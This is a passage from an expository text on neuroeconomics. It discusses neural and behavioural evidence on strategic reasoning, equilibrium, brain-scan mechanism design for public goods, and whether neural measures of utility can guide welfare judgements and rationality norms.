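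If guilt aversion is real, a theorist cannot write down the payoffs before considering how people will play. With θ at 0.6, the trustee does best to return exactly what she thinks the investor expects, whether that is nothing, $10 or $15. Any of these expectations would therefore be correct if both players held it. In the standard format, a trustee who moves last picks the outcome with her highest payoff, whatever the investor expected.

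A theorist could try to keep the format by treating "returning $10 to someone who expected $15" as a separate outcome. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's method derives utilities from choices between gambles over outcomes, and an experimenter can't easily offer a gamble whose prizes include the investor's expectations, which depend partly on what the investor thinks the trustee will choose. Psychological game theory extends the standard theory by letting payoffs depend on beliefs as well as actions. To apply it, economists need to measure what the players believe about one another, because they can't infer those beliefs from the trustee's choice alone. A trustee who returns $10 may be very averse to guilt and think the investor expected $10, or she may simply want the investor to have the money.

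## Strategic reasoning, beliefs and equilibrium

Guilt aversion makes a player's preferences depend on her beliefs, but in most games the two are separate. In those games, mistaken beliefs about each other can be enough to keep players from reaching equilibrium. Most of the neural evidence about strategy concerns players' beliefs rather than their preferences.

### Monkeys that play an inspection game

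A player who can profitably mix two actions must expect the same utility from both, or she would always take the better one. Dorris and Glimcher (2004), in *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*, used this property to look for neurons that encode what an action is worth in the inspection game. In this game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to pay a cost I to inspect. Each cell below gives the employee's payoff and then the employer's.

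| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 0.5, 2 − I | 0.5, 2 |
| Employee shirks | 0, 1 − I | 1, 0 |

If the employer inspects with probability q, the employee expects 0.5 from working and 1 − q from shirking, which are equal when q = 1/2. If the employee shirks with probability p, the employer expects 2 − p − I from inspecting and 2 − 2p from not inspecting, which are equal when p = I. So when inspection becomes more expensive, the employee should shirk more often, while the employer should keep inspecting half the time. This counterintuitive prediction fits the results of some experiments well. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* reports that when experimenters changed the payoffs of one chimpanzee in a pair, that animal's choices stayed close to half and half, as the theory predicts.

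Two monkeys played the employee against a computer for water. They looked at one target for a certain small drink ("work") or at another for a gamble on a drink twice as large ("shirk"). As the computer's inspection cost rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the monkeys gambled more often. The researchers recorded 52 eye-movement neurons in the lateral intraparietal area while the monkeys played. Average firing before a look at the risky target did not differ significantly across the five costs. It also did not change in 24 neurons when the two targets swapped places, so that the neuron's preferred location now offered the certain drink. The cells did respond to reward on other trials, where a coloured light told the monkey which target to look at. On those trials, they fired more before the light came on if their target offered the larger drink.

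These results fit the idea that the neurons encode expected utility, which equilibrium makes equal across actions. But Dorris and Glimcher did not measure the utilities separately. They inferred that the utilities were equal from the theory and from the monkeys' steady mixture of choices. The monkeys gambled more often than predicted when inspection reduced the computer's payoff slightly, and less often than predicted when inspection reduced it a lot, so the average amount of water they got from gambling varied from block to block. Either the animals' subjective values were equal even though the water was not, or the neurons' firing did not reflect modest differences in value. Single trials provide better evidence. The team used the computer's recent moves to estimate how attractive gambling was at each moment, and firing rose with this estimate in 23 of 48 neurons and fell in 6.

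Equal values also create a puzzle for Glimcher's thesis that the brain picks the option with the highest firing rate. When inspection costs 0.9, an employee in equilibrium shirks nine times in ten. But if working and shirking produce the same average rate with the same symmetric noise, each should be chosen half the time. Shirking can be chosen more often only if its average rate is higher or the noise is asymmetric. Dorris and Glimcher call the question of how equal firing rates produce unequal choice frequencies completely unanswered.

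A monkey could also equalise the returns from two actions without any beliefs about its opponent. Animals that choose between two sources of food often divide their choices in proportion to the rewards each source has supplied, a pattern known as the matching law. This equalises the average reward per choice. The monkeys' choices came close to this pattern, although they favoured the richer option somewhat more strongly than the law predicts. The experiment therefore supports equilibrium as a description of where repeated play can settle, but it provides little evidence about whether players reach it by reasoning.

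### Two thirds of the average

The guessing game tests the reasoning. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. Someone who expects the others to reason like that guesses 22. After k steps the guess is

50 × (2/3)^k,

which continues through 15 and 10 towards 0. The only equilibrium is for everybody to guess 0, since at any higher common guess each player would gain by going lower.

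Rosemarie Nagel, who ran the first experiments on this game, found that people mostly reason one or two steps ahead. According to *Exploring a Dualism of Human Rationality*, their guesses move towards equilibrium as they learn from repeated play. A guess of 22 breaks no axiom of expected utility. It is the best reply to the belief that the average will be 33. That belief is wrong if the others think further ahead, but if it is right, 22 beats the equilibrium guess of 0.

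Coricelli and Nagel (2009), in *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex*, scanned people playing a guessing game. They used the guesses to separate high-level reasoners, who expected others to think strategically, from low-level reasoners, who expected others to choose at random. High-level reasoning was associated with more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, as was a measure of "strategic IQ" related to winning. They concluded that the region has a crucial role in successful mentalizing. The guesses had already shown that people differ in depth of reasoning. The scans add a location and some support for the view that deeper guesses involve thinking about other minds, but they do not show that this thinking requires the region.

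Meghana Bhatt and Colin Camerer looked for a neural sign of equilibrium in *Self-referential thinking and equilibrium as states of mind in games* (2005). They scanned 16 people who made choices in eight games and stated what they thought the other player would do and what they thought that player expected of them. Choosing and stating beliefs generally produced different activity in the cingulate cortex and prefrontal areas, but the difference was small in equilibrium.

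If that holds up, a scan could give information that a choice does not, because a player can choose the equilibrium action by luck. But a small difference among 16 people is weak evidence that two mental processes are the same. A more mundane explanation is that people are more likely to reach equilibrium in easy games, which may demand little thought in either task.

### Learning how an opponent will react

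Suppose an employee in the inspection game shirks and is not inspected. If she just repeats choices that were rewarded, she will shirk again. If she keeps track of how often the employer inspects, she will lower her estimate of the chance of inspection and also shirk again. But if she considers what the employer has just learned about her, she will expect an inspection and may decide to work.

In *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans* (2008), Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty modeled this last kind of player, who learns how her own actions influence her opponent, and compared the model with brain activity. *The social brain*, a review, reports that this model explained people's choices better than models of the two simpler players did. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the reward a player should expect given her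 influence. Activity in the superior temporal sulcus tracked the difference between her expected and actual influence.

These results are correlations, but researchers have since tested two regions causally. In 2017 Hill and colleagues applied magnetic stimulation to people playing the same game. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) write in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* that the experiment identified the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain above the ear, as the core region for updating beliefs about one's influence. This matters to game theorists because choices shifted through the part of the model that deals with beliefs, while the money at stake stayed the same.

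Hsieh and colleagues studied 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 16 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 73 with none. All played 150 rounds as the employee against a computer they believed was a person. The patients with medial prefrontal damage earned as much as the others and gave as much weight to their influence on the employer, but they took longer to decide, apparently because they wanted more evidence before committing.

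This is hard to reconcile with a crucial role for the region in strategic thought, at least in this game. About half of the 33 patients had damage on only one side, but the results were similar among the 17 with damage on both. Other regions may have taken over after the injury, and the guessing game may require abilities that the inspection game does not. The model that measures influence also fit only slightly better than one in which players simply repeat choices that were rewarded. For the average participant, the two differed by about one point on an index of fit, with both scores above 300, so it is impossible to tell from many players' choices whether they were modelling their opponent at all. The influence model has some other support, because people who gave more weight to influence earned more (a correlation of 0.52) and the patients said they had tried to influence the employer.

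### Adjusting to an opponent's depth

A player who always reasons two steps ahead will beat some opponents and lose to others, so a good player has to work out how deeply each opponent is thinking. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this in a version of rock-paper-scissors with numbers, where 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3. Suppose an opponent has been playing 1 a lot. If he is just repeating himself, the best reply is 2. But if he is reasoning one step ahead, he will try to beat whatever number the player has been choosing. If that was also 1, he will play 2, and the best reply is 3.

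The study had 553 participants. Some faced computer opponents that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead and stayed at the same level for 40 rounds. Players could not tell these opponents from people, but they won more often than they lost against all three kinds, though by less against the deeper ones. About 78 per cent worked out the right level. These players reasoned more deeply than Nagel's, but hers could not observe an opponent before their first guess.

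The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each action at random with probability one third. A player who does this cannot be exploited, but only breaks even on average. These players did better by deviating from equilibrium, because their opponents had patterns to exploit. Their success supports the idea that players choose best replies to their beliefs and correct those beliefs by learning, but counts against equilibrium as a prediction of their behaviour.

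The researchers also trained a computer program to estimate, from whole-brain scans, how much a player was revising her belief about her opponent's level. For people whose scans it had not seen, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.82 with those of the behavioural model. In a new and more varied sample of 47 people, the correlation was 0.67. Surprise, reward and the passage of time did not explain the match. The program was much worse at recognising how many steps ahead a player was reasoning. Using activity after each round's result, it was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It was therefore far better at detecting a change in a player's belief about her opponent than at identifying the belief itself. The researchers also inferred the measure of belief revision from choices, and tested the program on only one type of game.

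People's beliefs about the situation also matter when the payoffs stay fixed. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, had people play repeated games against programs that modelled their thinking. Those who believed they were playing another person beat the sophisticated programs, while those who believed they were gambling in a casino lost to them. The rules and payoffs alone would give a theorist no reason to expect this difference. Brain scans can help to explore such effects, but Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2026), in *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal in theory of mind*, warn that earlier scans of rock-paper-scissors lacked suitable control tasks. Without such a task, researchers can mistake activity from making any quick choice for activity from mentalizing.

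### When players see the payoffs imprecisely

Beliefs about an opponent matter especially in games where players want to match each other's choices. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting the stag together, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing and would have done better to catch a hare. *Neural mechanisms mediating degrees of strategic uncertainty* reports that people treat such games much like lotteries and that both engage the same brain regions, including the anterior insula. Games in which players want to enter a market only if others stay out also recruit prefrontal regions linked to deeper strategic reasoning. The overlap with lotteries fits expected utility theory, which treats the other player's move as one more uncertain event.

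The theory often fails to predict how such a game will end. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) study a version in which a player who doesn't invest gets θ points whatever the other does. A player who invests gets 63 if the other also invests and 47 otherwise. If θ is below 47, both players should invest, and if it is above 63, neither should. Between those values, each player wants to do what the other does, so both investing and neither investing are equilibria.

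Now suppose that each player perceives θ with a little cognitive noise, like the noise that Khaw and colleagues used to explain risk aversion, and that everyone knows this. Anyone who perceives a number below 47 invests. A player who perceives exactly 47 thinks there is about an even chance that the other perceives something lower and will invest. Investing is therefore worth at least

½ × 63 + ½ × 47 = 55,

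so she invests as well, and so does someone who perceives a slightly higher number. The same reasoning then applies to that higher number, and the cutoff keeps rising until it reaches 55, where investing and staying out are equally good. A similar argument that starts at 63 pushes the cutoff down to 55. A small amount of noise has left only one equilibrium.

Economists knew this argument from the theory of global games, where players receive slightly different private information. In those games, a precise public signal such as a market price can bring back the multiple equilibria. If the noise comes from people's own perception, each person will read even a public number slightly differently, so the single equilibrium should survive. Frydman and Nunnari cite an earlier experiment in which making information public changed behaviour little.

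Their own test relies on the idea that the brain spreads a limited capacity over the range of values it expects. They recruited 300 people to play 300 rounds each without feedback. For one group, θ came from a narrow range around 55 (a standard deviation of about 4.5), and for the other from a wide range (a standard deviation of 20). The wide range should make people perceive each number less precisely and so respond less sharply to it. The model gives

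P(invest) = Φ((55 − θ) / (ω · σ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the range, ω measures how limited the brain's capacity is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the fitted value of ω, 1.057, someone offered 52 points for staying out should invest 74 per cent of the time after the narrow range but only 56 per cent after the wide one.

People responded more sharply to θ after the narrow range, as the model predicts. For each extra point on θ, the chance of investing fell by about 6 percentage points, compared with 4 after the wide range, and pairs coordinated 63.8 per cent of the time instead of 60.5. But the narrow-range slope was only about one and a half times as steep as the other, while the fitted formula implies that it should be at least three times as steep. People also invested more than half the time when θ was 55, where the model predicts an even split.

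The best-known rival, quantal response equilibrium, is a random utility model for games. It assumes that players perceive the payoffs exactly but choose with some error, and expect others to do the same. It also predicts that investment will decline smoothly as θ rises, but it doesn't explain why people would choose differently in the same game after playing a different range of games. In a second experiment, people played against a computer whose strategy they knew, so they had no uncertainty about their opponent. They still made errors, and Frydman and Nunnari estimate that noise in perceiving the payoffs accounts for roughly half the randomness in the original games.

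The experiment is better evidence for noise than for equilibrium. Reaching 55 by equilibrium reasoning takes many rounds of "she thinks that I think", more than most of Nagel's players managed. A player who reasons through far fewer steps, and expects her opponent to toss a coin, also values investing at 55 and uses the same cutoff. If she perceives θ with the same noise, her choices will follow the same formula and show the same effect of context. Frydman and Nunnari reject the version of limited reasoning in which players perceive the payoffs exactly, but their main result can't rule out a version in which perception is noisy. They recorded no brain activity and instead tested a hypothesis about neural coding on choices, which is how Gul and Pesendorfer said economists should treat ideas from psychology.

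### What has to change in equilibrium theory

None of these experiments contradicts a theorem about equilibrium. Nash proved that any game with finitely many players and actions has at least one combination of strategies, possibly mixed, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Guesses around 22 are evidence against using equilibrium to forecast what people will do the first time they meet a game, and Nagel's experiments had already established this before anyone scanned players' brains.

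The alternatives to standard equilibrium analysis keep most of game theory. Models of limited reasoning retain utility functions and best replies, and drop only the assumption that beliefs are correct. Frydman and Nunnari's model retains correct beliefs about strategies but changes what players know about the payoffs, so theorists can analyse it as an ordinary game with incomplete information. Brain data have contributed most where two such models fit the same choices, as when stimulation altered a player's beliefs about her influence while the stakes stayed the same. Economists cannot yet use these data to tell in which games people will play as equilibrium predicts.

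### Making honesty pay with a brain scan

Economists also use game theory to design rules, such as those for auctions and voting, that lead to good outcomes when people pursue their own interests. Public goods are a well-known obstacle to this work, called mechanism design, because they benefit people whether or not they pay. *Cooperation without punishment* explains that selfish people then have an incentive to free ride on others' contributions.

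Suppose 100 households could build a footbridge for $2,200. The bridge is worth $50 each to 60 of them and $10 each to the other 40, for a total of $3,400, so they should build it. Charging each high-value household $30 and each low-value household $10 would exactly cover the cost. But only the household knows its own value, and one report among 100 will rarely decide whether the bridge is built. Each high-value household can therefore save $20 by claiming to be a low-value one. If they all do so, the reported total is only $1,000 and the bridge isn't built. Theorists have proved that when values are private, no set of rules can in general ensure an efficient decision, cover the cost and leave everyone willing to take part.

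In 2009 Ian Krajbich and colleagues used brain readings to get round this result. They based what people paid on both their reports and an imperfect fMRI measure of their values. A simplified scheme shows why the measure need not be very good. Let the scan classify a household's value correctly with probability r, and fine the household F dollars if the scan and its report disagree. An honest household expects to pay (1 − r)F in fines and a dishonest one expects to pay rF. If lying saves T dollars in charges, honesty pays whenever

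(2r − 1) · F > T.

With the bridge, T is 20. The fine must be above $100 if the scan is right 60 per cent of the time, and above $25 if it is right 90 per cent of the time. Any accuracy above one half is sufficient if the fine is large enough. The village can also give every household a rebate equal to the fine an honest household expects to pay, so that honest people lose nothing on average. A household doesn't have to predict what its neighbours will report, so the scheme works even if its beliefs about them are wrong.

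The scheme depends heavily on attitudes to risk. With 60 per cent accuracy and a fine of $110, the rebate is $44. An honest high-value household gains $20 on average from the bridge after its $30 charge. But four times in ten the scan misreads it, and it ends up $46 worse off than if the village had built nothing. A household that dislikes risk might well refuse to join, and then not everybody accepts the scheme voluntarily. A more accurate scan reduces the problem because it allows smaller fines.

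The scan must also measure something that people can't fake. If a resident could make her scan show indifference by thinking about her taxes, she could lie in her report and the scan would match the lie. And r has to be about the same for everyone, or the village would keep fining honest people whose brains are hard to read.

In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell each subject how much money a public good will bring her and then check how often a brain scan identifies that value correctly. There is no such check for the value of a clean river. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports that, in earlier studies, charities and the public goods in laboratory games produced patterns of brain activity like those for private goods. But its own study found no clear correlation between activity in valuation regions and the amounts people said environmental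 proposals were worth to them. The stated amounts may have been inaccurate, or people may have arrived at them in different ways. In either case, a village could not yet use brain scans to set a fair fine for misreporting the value of a river.

The impossibility result still holds, because it applies only when nobody else has evidence about a person's value. Any evidence related closely enough to what people want would help in the same way, and some may be cheaper than a scan. Camerer cites an experiment in which players' pupils widened when they were deceiving a partner. Gul and Pesendorfer's argument doesn't cover this use of brain data either, because the theory of choice stays the same and the brain reading becomes part of the rules that people respond to.

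## Whether neural utility should guide welfare judgements and rational norms

In the footbridge scheme, the village scans its residents to check what they would pay. It could go further and use the scans to judge what is good for them, even when they would choose something else.

Economists usually judge a person's welfare by her choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, object that this treats two kinds of utility as one. Decision utility is the number that economists infer from choices, while experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

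People with normal memories can make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, but kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one.

Kahneman and colleagues think people remember a painful episode by averaging its worst moment and its end, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. For the 21 people whose pain clearly eased in the longer trial, pain averaged 8.5 on a 14-point scale after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the pain was worst at 60 seconds, they would remember the short trial as 8.5 and the long one as (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45. Of these 21 people, 17 chose the long trial, although it included all the pain of the short one and more.

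As an alternative standard, Kahneman and colleagues propose adding up how a person feels from moment to moment:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is how good or bad she feels at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and is zero when she feels neither good nor bad. They derive this from three axioms. Adding a neutral period leaves the total unchanged, feeling better at any moment never lowers it, and replacing one part of an episode with a better part raises it. The longer trial can't come out ahead under any such v, because the extra 30 seconds were unpleasant throughout.

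The formula also implies that if two lives contain the same moments, one that goes from misery to joy is no better than one that goes from joy to misery. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) questions the assumptions behind this result. He also thinks there is little evidence of a gap between decision and experienced utility. Kahneman and colleagues concede that their experiments cover a narrow range of short episodes. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) suggest that a broader source of error is people's tendency to underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances.

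### Wanting without liking

Some neuroscientists think the brain separates wanting something from enjoying it. Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan has tested this by making rats want something painful. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) put a rat in a chamber with a metal rod that delivered electric shocks. Whenever the rat came within 2 cm of the rod, a laser activated a group of dopamine-sensitive cells in its amygdala. Control rats, whose cells did not respond to the laser, soon avoided the rod and received fewer than two shocks per session on average. The stimulated rats received about 14, and they repeatedly climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the researchers turned off the laser, the number of shocks fell to less than 15 per cent of the earlier level.

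Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the rats put up with the shocks because the stimulation felt good by letting them switch on the laser without any shock. Some never did, yet they had been almost as strongly attracted to the rod as the others. This comparison relies on few animals, with only four such rats in the group described above and seven in a group that received broader stimulation.

*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which stimulated rats flinched at each shock just as control rats did. A rod without current did not attract them. The shocks therefore probably still hurt, although flinching is a reflex and rats cannot report what they feel.

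*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports similar results in humans. L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels, does not increase people's ratings of pleasure. When people take amphetamine, the rise in dopamine is a better predictor of how much more of the drug they want than of how much they like it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes a rival theory by Rolls, in which the brain specifies each goal only once, and that single specification makes an animal both work for the goal and enjoy reaching it. This would explain why wanting and liking usually go together, but it is harder to see how it would explain the results in rats.

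If Berridge is right, the signals that neuroeconomists have studied most may be the wrong ones for measuring welfare. Researchers identify signals of subjective value by their correlation with choice, and the stimulated rats chose the rod that shocked them. Warlow and colleagues found raised activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex of such rats. An economist who treated activity there as a measure of welfare might conclude that the shocks were good for them. Someone who shares Bentham's view of welfare needs a signal of liking, which may not be the signal that best predicts choice.

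### Which choices to trust

Bernheim doubts that any neural signal could replace choice as the standard of welfare. Researchers regard some brain activity as pleasure only because people choose the things that produce it, or say they feel good when it occurs. If researchers identify the signal from choices, they are already treating choice as the better guide. If they identify it from what people say, it is hard to see how they could use it to show that people are wrong about their own happiness.

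He sets out the problem formally. Let E be a person's circumstances, s her brain activity, u her well-being and h the happiness she reports. Then

u = V(s, E)
h = R(u, s, E).

Researchers can observe E, h and some of s, but not u, V or R. Suppose someone moves to the country and her reported happiness rises from 5 to 7. She may be happier, or she may be using the scale differently because her typical day has changed. A scan may show that her brain activity has changed too, but not whether the change belongs in V or in R. Researchers could solve the problem by assuming that reports rise with well-being and depend on nothing else, but Bernheim finds this assumption untenable.

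Bernheim also sees an obstacle in combining signals from different brain regions and times. If a person's brain activity today partly reflects her anticipation of tomorrow, adding the two days together might count tomorrow twice. He also doubts that welfare consists of brain activity alone. In *The Matrix*, machines feed people a simulated life while exploiting their bodies, and he points out that nobody roots for the machines. If someone always chose A over B, no matter how or when the choice was presented, and a neural measure ranked B higher, he would assume that the measure had missed something she cared about.

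Douglas Bernheim is more hopeful about using neural evidence to decide which choices to trust. He and Antonio Rangel propose that x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. By this rule, neither laptop is better than the other for the buyer who switches between A and B when the shop adds the decoy D. Both are better than D if she never buys D when A or B is available. Economists can rank more options if they find a good reason to disregard some of her choices.

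One reason to disregard a person's choice when judging her welfare is that she misunderstood what was on offer. Suppose someone chooses A when she hears both options described, but B when part of the description is in writing. If she had to read it in a dark room, we would trust her choice of A. Bernheim argues that we should do the same if a brain scan showed that her visual system was impaired. The scan would give us a reason to disregard her choice of B, though it wouldn't measure her welfare.

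Bernheim and Rangel apply this idea to a recovering alcoholic who drinks whenever he is with other drinkers, but who at other times would gladly commit to not drinking. They argue that alcohol directly triggers the dopamine signal that the brain uses to correct its predictions of reward, so the signal keeps indicating that drinking was better than predicted, however often he drinks. Being with drinkers therefore makes him expect too much from alcohol, so Bernheim and Rangel would respect his choice to commit and disregard his choice to drink when judging his welfare.

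Berridge's findings complicate this argument, because the alcoholic may know exactly how little he will enjoy the drink and want it anyway. When Warlow and colleagues turned off the laser, their rats almost stopped chewing the rod after a single shock and began to defend themselves against it, which suggests that they could recognise it as harmful. If the alcoholic is like these rats, he is not misinformed, and Bernheim's rule gives us no reason to disregard his choice. We could still side with his sober self, perhaps because we think drug-induced cravings should carry no weight, but that is a judgement about welfare, which neuroscience can't settle.

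### Whether a perfect measure would be enough

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli rejects the search for what he calls "true utility", a single objective quantity that could replace economists' construct of utility. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics* (2011), he distinguishes three notions that are easy to confuse.

| Notion | What it is | Source of the numbers | What makes numbers comparable between people |
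|---|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | A representation of preferences | Choices | Nothing, because the zero and unit are conventions |
| Experienced utility | How good or bad something feels | Reports, or bodily signs such as facial expressions | Possibly a shared neutral point |
| Neural utility | Subjective value, treated as utility itself | Brain activity that researchers match to choices or reports | A shared physical unit |

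These can come apart. The rats' neural utility for the rod, for example, may have been high while their experienced utility was low.

Fumagalli argues that experienced and neural utility are also hard to define and calibrate. People's reports of how they feel can conflict with bodily signs, and it is unclear which to trust. If Adam says he "really liked" the apple and Eve says she only "liked" it, she may have enjoyed it just as much but use words more sparingly. The remembered pleasure of a first date can change completely depending on how the relationship turns out. For neural utility, several ways of combining signals from different brain regions may fit the same data. Kahneman and colleagues regard measuring experienced utility as "a difficult technical problem, not a hopeless quest", and the problems Fumagalli lists do not prove them wrong.

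His deeper objection would apply even to a perfect measure. We would still need to know whether a person should maximise the pleasure she feels, anticipates or remembers, over what period, and how much pleasure matters compared with freedom or achievement. Measurements can't answer these questions, so a neural measure can guide welfare judgements only if a theory of welfare justifies using it. *(F)utility Exposed* (2022) concludes that such measures could not directly inform policy even if researchers solved every problem of measurement.

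A measure of welfare does need a theory of welfare, but this applies equally to measures based on choice. An economist who judges welfare by choices assumes that it is good for people to get what they would choose, which is also a theory of welfare. Fumagalli says that decision theory is neutral about what welfare is. That is true of decision theory as an account of choice, but an economist who recommends a policy has to take a position. Fumagalli himself later defends one in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

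A measure can also be useful before we have a complete theory of welfare. Almost every such theory counts needless pain as bad, so if two treatments differed only in how much they hurt, a perfect measure of pain would show which was better, whether or not anything besides pleasure and pain matters. Kahneman and colleagues claim little more than this, since they say their analysis applies only in cases where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard. Fumagalli replies that the difficulty is identifying those cases.

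One of Kahneman's own examples supports the reply. In an experiment with 682 patients undergoing a colonoscopy, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. The researchers hoped this would make patients more willing to return if they needed another examination. A perfect measure of pain would show that the longer procedure hurt more in total, but whether it was worse for the patients also depends on how much their memories and future health matter.

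### Comparing one person with another

We can't compare one person's utility with another's from their choices alone. Brain activity might seem to make this comparison possible, because it can be measured in the same unit, pulses per second, in every brain. Fumagalli quotes Glimcher's suggestion that neural measurement might permit "direct inter-individual comparisons of welfare".

To see what this would require, suppose that person i's welfare is

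W_i = a_i + k_i · n_i,

where n_i is the strength of her neural signal, a_i sets her zero and k_i is how much welfare each unit of the signal represents. If £20 raises Ann's signal by 10 and Ben's by 6, and k is 1 for both, Ann gains more from the money. But if Ben's k is 2, he gains 12 and she gains 10. Neither their scans nor their choices would differ between the two cases. A shared physical scale therefore allows us to compare gains in welfare only if we also assume that k is the same for everyone.

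Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people share a neutral point between pleasure and pain. Similarly, when someone puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water at different temperatures, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. A shared neutral point would give everyone's scale the same zero. We could then say that one person is suffering and another is not, but not whether a gain to one outweighs a loss to the other, because that depends on how the units of their scales compare.

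Some evidence suggests that people also use pain scales in similar ways. During 53 colonoscopies, an observer estimated the patient's discomfort every minute. A score based on these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. This is better evidence than a match between two ratings from the same patient, since someone who likes high numbers would use them both times. But the observer could see only what the patients expressed, and a stoical patient in severe pain would look and sound much like one in mild pain.

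Range adaptation is a reason to doubt that k is the same for everyone, because it changes how strongly even a single monkey's value cells respond to each extra drop of juice. If people's cells adapt to the sums they are used to, £20 might produce a smaller response in a rich person than in a poor one even if they enjoyed it equally. We might still treat k as equal by default, as we assume a broken leg hurts a stranger about as much as it would hurt us. Human brains are similar, which gives this assumption some support, but we can't confirm it from the scans.

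### Whether the brain's limits weaken the axioms

The usual view is that facts about the brain can't count against the axioms as norms of rationality, because violations are simply mistakes. A brain scan of a child who thinks 7 × 8 is 54 may explain the mistake, but it has no bearing on arithmetic. People's own corrections support this view. When Kahneman's subjects compared descriptions of a long and a short painful episode, they almost always chose the short one. They preferred the long one mainly when they judged each episode on its own.

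The main problem with this view is that it requires a way to identify mistakes without assuming the axioms are correct. People do correct themselves about painful episodes, but independence is a harder case. Savage broke the axiom when he first considered Allais's choices, then decided on reflection that he had been wrong. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people the arguments on both sides in 1974, most of those who had broken the axiom stood by their choices. We need an argument for independence itself to call these choices mistakes. Neuroscience can't supply one, and finding neurons that weight probabilities wouldn't show that the choices were rational either.

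Another view starts from the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Someone with transitive preferences over 100 goods has to avoid cycles in all 161,700 possible sets of three. Nobody could guarantee this, because neurons are noisy, so on this view people have no duty to satisfy the axioms in full.

But a standard can be correct even if nobody has a duty to meet it. Someone who can't multiply two seven-digit numbers in her head isn't to blame for getting the answer wrong, but it is still wrong. What she can do also depends on whether she has tools such as a pencil or a calculator. The stamp collector may be unable to rule out every cycle in her preferences, but she can fix the one that is costing her thirty cents once somebody points it out. The brain's limits therefore affect whom we should blame and what advice is worth giving, but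 they don't make a cycle of preferences any less costly.

A more ambitious argument is that choices that violate the axioms can be the best ones available, because precise neural coding uses energy. The shopper with normalized values chooses between snack A, worth 30, and snack B, worth 25. She takes B 14 per cent of the time, so she loses an average of 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 units per choice. When the shop adds a snack worth 20, she takes B 19 per cent of the time and the new snack 3 per cent of the time, and her average loss rises to 0.19 × 5 + 0.03 × 10 = 1.25 units. If the extra neural activity needed to avoid these mistakes would be as bad for her as losing 2 units per choice, she is better off making them, even though her choices violate regularity.

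This argument depends on expected utility. The noisy code is justified because it gives her more value on average, after subtracting the value of the resources that coding uses. Someone who rejected the independence axiom would need another reason to rank codes by their averages. The argument therefore supports applying the axioms to whole ways of choosing instead of to single purchases, but it does not support giving them up.

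What the code is best for also matters. Kahneman and colleagues point out that natural selection favours fitness, which need not mean more pleasure or less pain. A code that helped our ancestors survive could serve a modern shopper badly, and even one that suits her everyday purchases may not suit a rare and important decision. Someone choosing a pension can avoid an expensive mistake by spending an hour with a calculator, and the energy needed to fire neurons is not a good reason to skip the calculation.
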